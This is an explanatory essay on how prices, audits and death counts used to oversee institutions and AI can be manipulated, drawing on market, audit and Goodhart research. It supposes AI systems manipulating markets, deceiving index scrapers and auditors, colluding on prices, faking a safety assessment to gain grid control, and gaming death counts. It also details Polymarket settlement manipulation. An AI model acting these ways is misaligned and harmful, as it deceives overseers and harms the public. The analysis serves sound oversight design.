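More than half of the price gap created by Rasooly and Rozzi's bets remained after two months. They excluded markets where the bet would have cost over 200 units of the site's currency, so no false signal cost more than about $2. The markets were small, averaging 27 traders. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, where 33% of the change reversed within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Recovery also seemed faster when another forecasting site covered the same question, though that difference could be due to chance.

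A price can stay wrong because traders learn from it. A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance but sees a price of 55 cents may conclude that other people know something. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a false price never recovered if traders fully adopted it as their belief. Small changes are more persuasive than large ones because they look plausible, so an AI might find it cheaper and safer to move a hundred prices slightly than one price a lot.

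In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi manipulated prices in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for real dollars. They spent an average of $15.72 to move each price by 4 points, and some of the effect again lasted until the experiment ended about a week later. A busy market with millions of dollars at stake would be much more expensive to move. Rasooly and Rozzi also cite a racetrack experiment in which the effects of misleading bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, possibly because regular gamblers had seen many similar races and broadly agreed on the odds.

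### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Manipulators can profit without deceiving other traders if a contract pays out based on another market's price. They can buy the contract and then push that price for a few seconds. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports evidence of this in a contract that Polymarket launched in February 2026, which paid $1 if Bitcoin ended a five-minute period at or above its starting price.

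After the launch, large orders began to arrive on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each period. The imbalance between buying and selling in those seconds rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large when the bet was close to even, because a small price change is then most likely to decide the outcome. About a quarter of the price change in these close cases reversed within the next ten seconds, as one would expect if some of the orders had nothing to do with Bitcoin's value.

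Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of periods with the most lopsided late trading. In ordinary periods, a side that traders gave at least a 90% chance lost 1% of the time. In the lopsided periods, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. They labelled 821 accounts as manipulators. Over about two months, these accounts made a total of $8.2 million in the lopsided periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

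The profit figure is uncertain because Dai and colleagues chose the accounts partly for having made money in those periods, and some may only have been lucky. Genuine news may also have caused some of the late changes. Better evidence comes from a rule change on 14 August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds. A push that raises the price by $60 for the last ten seconds raises that average by only $10. After the switch, late pushes against the favourite no longer won more often than usual. The accounts that the same method identified as manipulators in the 79 days before the switch had made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods, but they made only $8,000 in an equal period afterwards. News about Bitcoin continued after the switch, so it can't have been the main cause of the late changes.

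A longer contract helps too, because more ordinary trading affects the result. The late rise was only about 7% for Polymarket's 15-minute contract, which at the time settled the same way as the five-minute one.

Holding Bitcoin's price at a false level for a day costs far more than disturbing it for ten seconds. A government that used a price as an indicator would therefore do better to average it over days or weeks. A manipulator would then have to keep paying while other people had time to trade against the false price. The drawback is that the government would also notice genuine changes later.

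### When a price stops revealing the need for a rescue

A price can also become less useful without manipulation, because someone acts on it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem for bank supervisors and others who use prices to decide when to intervene.

Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 20 to the bank's value. Traders know what each bank is worth and expect the supervisor to act.

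| Value without a rescue | Rescue expected? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 40 |
| 40 | Yes | 60 |
| 60 | No | 60 |
| 80 | No | 80 |

A price of 60 could mean that a bank is worth 40 and the supervisor will rescue it, or that it is worth 60 and the supervisor will leave it alone. Every price from 50 up to 70 is ambiguous in this way, so the price is least helpful for the banks closest to the cutoff for rescue.

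If the supervisor has no other information, no price for the weaker bank is stable. If the supervisor decides to leave banks priced at 60 alone, traders will pay only 40 for the bank worth 40. But the supervisor will see from that price that the bank is weak and rescue it, so traders will pay 60 again. The same cycle occurs if the supervisor announces a fixed rule, such as rescuing every bank priced below 50. Bond and colleagues suggest that in practice dealers might stop trading in such banks.

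The supervisor can tell the two banks apart if its own inspections are accurate enough. Suppose its estimate of a bank's value is never wrong by more than 8. The estimate will be between 32 and 48 for the bank worth 40, and between 52 and 68 for the bank worth 60. These ranges don't overlap, so the price and the estimate together identify the bank. If the error can be as large as 12, the ranges are 28 to 52 and 48 to 72, and an estimate of 50 fits both banks. In general, the largest possible error must be less than half of what the rescue adds, which here means less than 10.

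Errors slightly below 10 can still lead to unnecessary rescues. If traders expect the supervisor to rescue some banks worth a little over 50, the share prices of those banks rise and become harder to tell apart from those of weaker banks, so the supervisor may rescue them. If it watches debt prices instead, it may rescue too few banks. Watching both prices prevents both mistakes, and publishing its own estimate before trading also prevents the unnecessary rescues. Neither remedy works if the supervisor's estimates are too poor.

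Another option is a contract that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. If the bank's price is 60, the bank is worth 40 when the contract trades near its full value and 60 when the contract is nearly worthless. This approach requires active markets in both the contract and the bank's shares.

There is some evidence that real prices behave this way. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, which found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly bad inspection results. Investors apparently expected the supervisor to make the banks fix their problems.

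The model also assumes that traders already know what each bank is worth. In a later draft, *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue that intervention can give speculators less reason to trade on what they know. For example, a trader who discovers that a bank is in trouble might bet on its price falling. If the fall leads to a rescue, the price recovers and the trader may earn nothing from the discovery.

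The same problem would affect the contract on village deaths if the government promised to reopen the clinic whenever the price rose too high. A low price could mean that the closure was harmless, or that traders expected the government to reverse it. Traders could instead bet on how many people would die if the clinic stayed closed, with all bets cancelled if it reopened. But the more reliably the government reopened the clinic in response to bad forecasts, the more often it would cancel the bets of people who had correctly predicted harm.

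Some corrections don't create this ambiguity. If intervening makes the security less valuable, as when a supervisor sells a bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, the price falls further as the bank weakens. Shares in the company that supplies the regional AI could behave similarly if the penalty for bad results were losing the contract.

### Argentina's inflation figures

Shop prices can expose a false official statistic. In early 2007, Argentina's government replaced staff who worked on the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, and reported inflation soon looked much too low to many Argentines. The government had a financial motive, since lower reported inflation reduced what it owed on bonds linked to the index.

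The economist Alberto Cavallo wrote software that collected prices every day from supermarkets' websites. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013) he compared the results with official figures from October 2007 to March 2011. Online prices in Argentina rose by roughly 20% a year, while official inflation was roughly 8%. At those rates, a basket of goods costing 100 pesos at the start would have cost about 186 pesos by the end based on online prices, compared with 130 based on the official figures.

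The gap between online and official inflation in Argentina might have arisen because online prices differed from those in ordinary shops. To check this, Cavallo used the same method in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The online indexes there broadly matched official inflation, so the method was unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

The government could falsify the official index by controlling one institute, but to falsify Cavallo's it would have had to make supermarkets advertise thousands of false prices, which customers would have expected to pay. In 2011 it fined private economists who published their own inflation estimates, but it had less power over Cavallo, who worked in the United States. *The Economist* stopped printing the official figure in 2012, and the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013. The institute's figures became credible again only after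 a new government took office in December 2015, years after the false statistic was exposed.

The government did try to influence the shop prices themselves. Diego Aparicio and Cavallo found in *Targeted Price Controls on Supermarket Products* (2021) that official limits on the prices of selected goods lowered inflation only slightly and temporarily. Companies responded by launching new varieties at higher prices. An index of only the controlled goods would have missed these varieties, which is a reason to collect as many prices as possible and not to publish the list of tracked goods in advance.

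Online prices may be easier to falsify now that software can set a different one for each visitor. A shop's AI could detect the program collecting data for a price index and show it lower prices than customers pay, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test. Comparing the collected prices with customers' receipts would reveal the difference.

### When AI systems trade and set prices

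Prices are hard to falsify partly because traders compete to profit from any error. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether AI traders would compete in this way. They simulated a market in which several programs had some information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how to profit from it. If the asset were worth 100 and traded at 90, competing traders would quickly buy until the price was close to 100. If they all bought slowly, the price might reach only 94, and each could keep buying for less than the asset was worth.

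The programs learned to trade cautiously, although nobody had instructed them to and they could not communicate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In some markets, the programs traded cautiously until a price movement suggested that a rival was trading more aggressively. They then all traded aggressively for a while, which made the rival's move unprofitable. In other markets, the programs learned badly. A program would lose money on an aggressive trade through bad luck and never try it again, even though such trades were profitable on average. All the programs made the same mistake, so none competed. In both cases, the price revealed less of the traders' information.

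This was a simulation with fairly simple learning programs, and a more capable AI might avoid the second mistake while getting better at the first strategy. Some evidence also comes from real shops. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put language models in charge of prices in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went.

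AI traders could also make prices harder to falsify. They can read more documents than any person, and they could notice a false price in an obscure market that nobody now watches. Rasooly and Rozzi note that automated programs already did a large share of the trading on Manifold. Those programs did not fully correct the false prices there, but better ones might.

How informative market prices are depends largely on whether the AI traders know different things. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira found that language models in a simulated stock market closely followed the strategies in their instructions, and warned that similar instructions could make many of them act alike. Ten thousand traders who rely on the same model and read the same AI-written news may make the same mistakes and add little more information than one.

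An AI that both trades and runs public services could also profit by betting that buses will be late and then delaying them. The buses really would be late, so even a perfectly accurate record of their arrival times would not reveal the manipulation. Gil reports similar fears that new markets on drug trials and flight cancellations will tempt human gamblers to interfere with the trials or get flights cancelled.

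### Prices count money, not people

Suppose 50 village households would each pay up to 300 a year to keep their clinic, and 950 other households would each pay up to 20 for the tax cut that closing it would allow. The villagers' total is 15,000 and the others' is 19,000, so closing the clinic looks efficient. If the villagers were richer and would each pay 600, their total would be 30,000 and keeping the clinic would look efficient, even though their medical needs were the same. Prices do not reflect the needs of people who have no money to spend.

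Prices of goods and services also share a weakness with surveys, because both depend on what people want. If an AI persuaded villagers that the bus to the city was good enough, they would be willing to pay less for a clinic.

Forecasting markets are different because their contracts pay out on what happens. A rich trader who is wrong loses money to better-informed traders, and a poor villager's knowledge can still affect the price if someone richer hears it and bets on it. But an exchange first has to offer a contract on the number of deaths in three small villages. Exchanges earn fees from trading, and few people would trade that contract.

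## Independent audits

A government can send an auditor to three villages that are too small for any exchange to cover. An auditor is an outsider who examines an organisation's records or activities and reports on them. Suppose the regional government orders a yearly audit of its AI's health services but lets the AI hire the auditor. One firm interviews patients of the closed clinic and writes a damning report. Another reads the AI's own summaries and finds nothing wrong. The AI can get a good report next year without bribing anyone, by hiring the second firm again.

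Most audits by outside firms involve this conflict of interest. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies whose debt it rates and the other paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

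### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

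Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
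- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

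Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit; such reports were 80% less likely under the new one. The figures for particles in chimney smoke show how auditors had been cheating.

| Share of plants with particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

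Under the old system, the colleges found 59% of plants above the limit for particles, while the auditors reported only 7%. Some plants may have run their filters harder on audit days, which they knew in advance, but that wouldn't explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because making up an unremarkable reading cost less than measuring an excellent one. Auditors made up fewer readings under the new system, but they did not stop entirely.

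Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved, rather than only replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment tested the four measures as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. The bonus was probably not enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the highest pay was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest, so an auditor who cared only about that year's income could still have done better by inventing readings.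 Fear of losing future work probably mattered too. The measures also depend on one another. If nobody had repeated the measurements, auditors could have invented readings and still collected the higher fee, and if plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. More honest audits probably had the most effect at the dirtiest plants because the regulator was more likely to punish them severely. In the regulator's records, threats of closure and orders to cut off the electricity made up over 70% of actions against plants that exceeded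 the limit more than tenfold, but under 10% of actions against plants less than 50% over it.

The size of this effect depends on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were real. The new system also didn't lead more plants to file audits, and roughly 30% in each group filed none in a given year. Over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might have begun to collude with the auditors.

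### Village roads and a public lottery

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, whereas an earlier one in Indonesia, described in Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), changed the chance of an audit separately. More than 600 villages were about to build roads with public money, and government auditors would normally have examined about 4% of the projects. Before the villages started, Olken told a random selection of them that auditors would definitely come.

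He needed a measure of theft that did not depend on those auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, then priced the materials locally. By the engineers' estimates, about 28% of the money that officials claimed to have spent was missing in villages with the usual risk of an audit. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

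Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where officials knew that auditors were coming. The officials were not certain to be punished, and many of the auditors' findings were about faulty procedures and records. Officials in those villages also gave more jobs on the project to their relatives, which may have partly replaced theft.

Olken also tested whether residents could monitor the projects themselves. Inviting more of them to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (2009) compared villagers' beliefs about corruption in their road project with the engineers' estimates and found only a weak relationship. Villagers could recognise an inflated price for gravel but not an inflated quantity, and officials cheated almost entirely on quantities. An AI that knew what residents could notice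 could likewise choose harms they would miss, whereas an auditor who digs up the road doesn't depend on what residents notice.

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Because the draw is public, a mayor can't bargain to stay off the list and the auditing agency can't exempt its friends. A public draw would also help against an AI that could predict or influence a selection made by computer.

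In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities whose audit reports came out before the 2004 local elections with those whose reports came out afterwards. They found that corrupt mayors did worse when the report came out before the election, especially where a local radio station could publicise it. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that municipalities with a past audit had 8% less corruption when auditors returned. They attributed this mostly to fear of legal penalties and other consequences besides losing elections.

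Brazil's 8% reduction is not directly comparable with Gujarat's 80%, because it measures corruption by the people being audited rather than false reporting by auditors. The Brazilian estimate also leaves out any corruption that the lottery deterred everywhere, since municipalities that had not yet been audited knew they might be next. Both Brazil and Indonesia used government auditors, so neither result shows what happens when the audited party pays the auditor.

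### How often to check

Punishment deters someone who weighs costs and benefits only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

If inspectors repeat 20% of an auditor's measurements and always recognise a false one, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter cheating. An auditor who saves 10,000 rupees by inventing a reading must stand to lose over 50,000. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from hospitals in Buenos Aires that higher wages, which give officials more to lose, reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

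Repeated random checks are much more likely than a single check to catch a persistent cheat. If one check has a 20% chance of catching the cheat, ten have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance, provided that inspectors make each random choice independently.

| Number of false reports | Chance of detection if a repeat always exposes a false report | Chance of detection if a repeat exposes half of them |
|---|---|---|
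| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% |

The last column assumes that a repeat has a separate 50% chance of exposing each false report. If a cheat has found a trick that the inspectors' method always misses, more repeats don't help.

Random checks are therefore good at catching repeated falsification but often miss a single decisive act. If inspectors check one report in five, they will soon catch an AI that inflates bus punctuality figures every week. But an AI that needs to falsify only one report, such as the safety assessment that gives it control of the power grid, has an 80% chance of escaping the check. People should always check the reports behind a decision they could not reverse, using more than one method.

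The threat of a penalty may also work differently on an AI. An auditor in Gujarat might have feared losing its licence, but if an AI files a false report, its owner or developer pays the fine. They might respond by fixing the AI or by making its false reports harder to find.

### Auditors who rely on AI

In Gujarat, someone could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney. Much of today's audit work is reading documents, and AI increasingly does some of the reading. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) lists uses such as summarising minutes, categorising contracts and matching documents to sampled transactions.

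In 2024, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked the country's six largest audit firms how they tested automated tools before using them. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that all six had some process for this, but none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences. They were also still working out how to test tools that contained AI. Their answers are over two years old, and the firms may have improved since.

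In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first guidance on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator. The guidance recommends that one language model review another's work where appropriate, because different models may have different biases. It adds that a model can meaningfully review its own output if the instructions give it different priorities. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, and suggests that a reviewer might form a separate view to compare with the AI's answer.

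Asking the same model again may catch a one-off mistake, but it is less likely to catch an error that comes from how the model learned. Suppose a company's AI checks invoices and lets through 50 of every 1,000 fraudulent ones. The auditor's AI also misses 5%. If the two AIs' errors are unrelated, the auditor's AI will miss only two or three of the 50. If the company and the auditor use the same model, and it misses the same invoices in both jobs, all 50 will get through. Dishonest staff could make this worse by testing false invoices on the model until it accepts them.

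Using a different company's model only partly solves the problem, because different models can share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Audit firms may struggle to find shared faults because, according to the FRC, they usually can't obtain the data a model was trained on.

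Independence therefore requires more than a separate audit firm with no shares in its client. The firm should also know which AI models its client uses and choose one with different weaknesses. It should get some evidence directly from banks, suppliers or patients rather than through the client's AI. As with death certificates, people should redo a random sample of the work from the original documents. Using an AI developer's own model to audit that developer would be especially unwise.

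A firm could also train an AI auditor the way Gujarat paid its human auditors, by rewarding it for matching repeat measurements. The AI would then learn to agree with whoever made the repeats, even when they were wrong. If it could predict which items they would repeat, it would need to be accurate only on those. Tentative evidence suggests that Gujarat's auditors also adjusted to the risk of a check, becoming more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise measurement showed that checks could happen there.

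In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors themselves. Its recent rule changes on technology do not specifically cover AI, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, and audit firms assume that older standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly. The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year and publishes the results. TheCorporateCounsel.net reports in *AI* (2026) that the share of Ernst & Young's inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. The firm credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including greater use of AI.

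Either better audits or gentler inspections could produce such a fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues there is reason to suspect that inspectors are under pressure to "turn a blind eye" to the largest firms. The deficiency rate can't settle this suspicion because the same inspectors produce the rate. A second body could settle it by re-inspecting a random sample of the audits that passed, as the engineering colleges did with chimneys. Britain is also reducing its formal inspections. Board Agenda reports that the FRC will rely more on audit firms' own systems for managing quality, while those firms are giving more work to AI.

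### Legal audits of AI developers

Illinois has passed the first American law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not require audits. The annual audits in Illinois start on 1 January 2028. They apply to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

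These audits will mostly examine procedures and documents. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's own written plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

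The auditor checks whether the developer has implemented and followed its framework, as the section requires, as well as whether the document exists. If a developer has promised to test a model before release, the auditor can ask for the test records. But the audit provisions do not require the auditor to repeat the tests or measure any harm the model has caused. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different section, outside the required audit, so an auditor could approve a developer's procedures without checking whether the developer had reported every incident.

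| | Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois bill, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result |
| Repeat checks | A random 20% of measurements, without warning | None required by the audit provisions |
| Reward for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | None in the audit provisions |
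| What the auditor examines | Mainly pollution at the plant | Compliance with the section and internal controls |

The Illinois bill resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. It bans tying the auditor's payment to results, which prevents a crude bribe, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The bill also forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other, though it is less clear how this applies to ordinary business between them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that the accounting firm Deloitte would make Claude models available to about 470,000 staff. A large customer depends on its supplier even if it owns none of the supplier's shares.

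Some protections are stronger. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but it can make its own redactions to protect trade secrets and security details.

The law defines a catastrophe as an incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Examining procedures makes some sense for these risks, because waiting for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate would be too harmful. But auditors could examine more common outcomes, such as how often a model evades its monitoring or takes actions its users have forbidden. They could rerun a random 20% of the developer's safety tests without warning, or compare its incident reports with customer complaints, much as regulators can compare a self-driving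 car operator's crash reports with police records.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the chance of detection were 20%, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $200,000, which a developer could easily recover by releasing a profitable model a day early. Bad publicity might cost it much more. But because the audit checks a developer against its own framework, the easiest way to avoid a bad report may be to promise less in that framework.

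## What happens when a hard indicator becomes a target

When a developer promises less in its safety framework to pass its audit, the audit has become a target. Death counts, air monitors and prices can become targets too, for hospitals, local officials or an AI that runs public services. These indicators may be subject to the Goodhart effect even though they are hard to falsify.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's claims

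In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by steering whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

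*Goodhart's law* (2018), an account in Goodhart's name that a blog reposted, calls the original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He had noticed that the measures the banks had picked as targets seemed to break down most. He added that authorities who set a target often want to claim success, so they may tolerate manipulation by the people they regulate. A government that had staked its reputation on an AI would have the same reason to accept a low death count without asking how the AI achieved it.

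The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a broader claim at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect matters most for hard indicators, because a target can make people behave worse even if nobody falsifies a reading.

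One of Campbell's examples was a death count. Early in the Vietnam War, estimates of enemy casualties were implausibly high and impossible to verify, so the US military began to count only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. This count was a harder indicator than the estimates, but commanders also used it to judge individual units, which gave soldiers a reason to add to the body count as well as to gain ground. Campbell thought this pressure was partly responsible for the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians.

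### Four variants, applied to deaths

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can make it a worse guide to the goal, only some of which involve cheating.

The regressional effect comes from chance. Suppose the regional AI tries 100 ways of organising rural health care, each in a district with about 100 expected deaths a year. Chance alone typically moves each count by about 10. If the plans' true effects typically differ from the average by about 5 deaths, the variance of the counts is 5² + 10² = 125, and only a fifth of it comes from the plans. A plan whose district records 25 fewer deaths than average therefore probably prevents only about five of them. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure can avoid this. It is the mildest of the four effects, because the winning plan is still likely to be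 better than average and another year's count would show how much of its lead was luck.

An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes a measure far outside the range in which people learned to trust it. Places with low death rates today also tend to have enough food, decent doctors and little violence. An AI optimising only to minimise deaths could go further to prevent them than any existing society does. It might keep dying patients on ventilators for months against their wishes, or confine frail people to bed so that they couldn't fall. These people would be alive, so recording deaths more accurately would not reveal a problem.

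Sometimes the relationship between an indicator and what people value was never as simple as it looked. Suppose that each safety rule saves one life a year, and that people find *r* rules as burdensome as the loss of 0.01*r*² lives. Five rules save five lives and impose a burden equivalent to losing 0.25 lives, which an analyst could easily overlook. Two hundred rules save 200 lives but impose a burden equivalent to losing 400. In other cases the relationship changes at a threshold. A health service can reduce deaths up to a point by preventing and curing disease, but beyond that point the only way to reduce them further may be to prolong dying.

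Acting to change a measure can break the link that made it informative. A low number of deaths from heart attacks usually suggests that people have healthy hearts. If the AI fills the region with ambulances and defibrillators, fewer people will die of heart attacks, although just as many will have them. The ambulances are worth having, but the death count is now a poorer guide to the population's health. The AI could also move dying patients to hospices across the regional border, which would lower the region's count without preventing any deaths.

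An adversarial effect needs a second party with its own aims. Suppose the government promises a ten-year contract to the company whose AI achieves the largest fall in the death rate. One company volunteers for trial districts where young families are about to move in. Their arrival will lower the death rate, so the company will win the contract even if its AI is no better than its rivals'. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) gives the similar example of hospitals that admit healthy patients to improve their scorecards. The reward can also create the conflict. In a possibly invented story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Similarly, the mortality ratio gave English hospitals a reason to record more palliative care.

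Making tampering harder (a higher *T*) helps against false records and might deter the AI from moving patients across the border. It doesn't help with the cases involving luck, ambulances or ventilators, because the count in those cases is accurate.

### How larger rewards make a reading less informative

When an indicator can be gamed, the size of the reward matters as well as the difficulty of gaming. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this. In a simple version, agents such as hospitals or AI systems differ in their true quality *q* and their gaming ability *g*, which covers both their skill at raising the reading without improving quality and their willingness to do so.

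Suppose each extra point on the reading earns a reward of *b*, and adding *a* points by gaming costs *a*²/(2*g*). The agent's net gain from gaming is

*ba* − *a*²/(2*g*),

which is largest when *a* = *bg*. So

reading = *q* + *bg*.

If every agent had the same gaming ability, all the readings would rise by the same amount, and a government could simply subtract it. The trouble is that *g* varies, so a high reading could come from high quality or from a talented cheat. If quality and gaming ability are independent, their variances add, and

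share of variation due to quality = σq² ÷ (σq² + *b*²σg²),

where σq and σg are the standard deviations of quality and gaming ability. The table sets σq to 1.

| Reward, *b* | Share due to quality on a softer indicator (σg = 0.5) | Share due to quality on a harder indicator (σg = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

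Making gaming five times as hard for everyone divides each agent's *g* by five, which turns the softer indicator into the harder one. The reward must then be five times as large to cause the same loss of information. The harder indicator still loses information as the reward *b* grows, and *b* could be very large for an AI that will lose control of a region's services if the death count is bad.

The reward for good figures can also grow without any decision by the government. Frankel and Kartik found that showing agents' actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If insurers and investors start using the same mortality figures as the government, hospitals have more to gain from low figures, and the government learns less from them.

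Gaming ability, *g*, may vary in an unusual way for AI. Ten copies of the same model have nearly the same *g*, so a reading might still correctly rank the ten services they run. But if a government compares this year's model with last year's, an increase in gaming ability will look like an increase in quality.

### Responding less strongly

A government partly controls *b*, because it decides how much depends on the reading. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a later model of how strongly a decision-maker should respond to the reading.

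Suppose a government funds each hospital according to its estimated quality, and gets the estimate by multiplying the hospital's reading by a weight *b*. That weight is now also the hospital's reward for each extra point. If *q* and *g* are both measured from their averages, the error in the estimate is

*b*(*q* + *bg*) − *q* = (*b* − 1)*q* + *b*²*g*,

and when *q* and *g* are independent the average squared error is (1 − *b*)²σq² + *b*⁴σg². In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example both standard deviations are 1.

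| Weight on the reading, *b* | Share of variation due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A weight of zero prevents gaming only because the government ignores the reading. A weight of 1 would be right if hospitals never gamed the reading, but once they do, it is as bad as a weight of zero. A government that kept re-estimating the relationship as hospitals changed their behaviour would settle at 0.68, where the weight it uses matches the weight estimated from the latest data.

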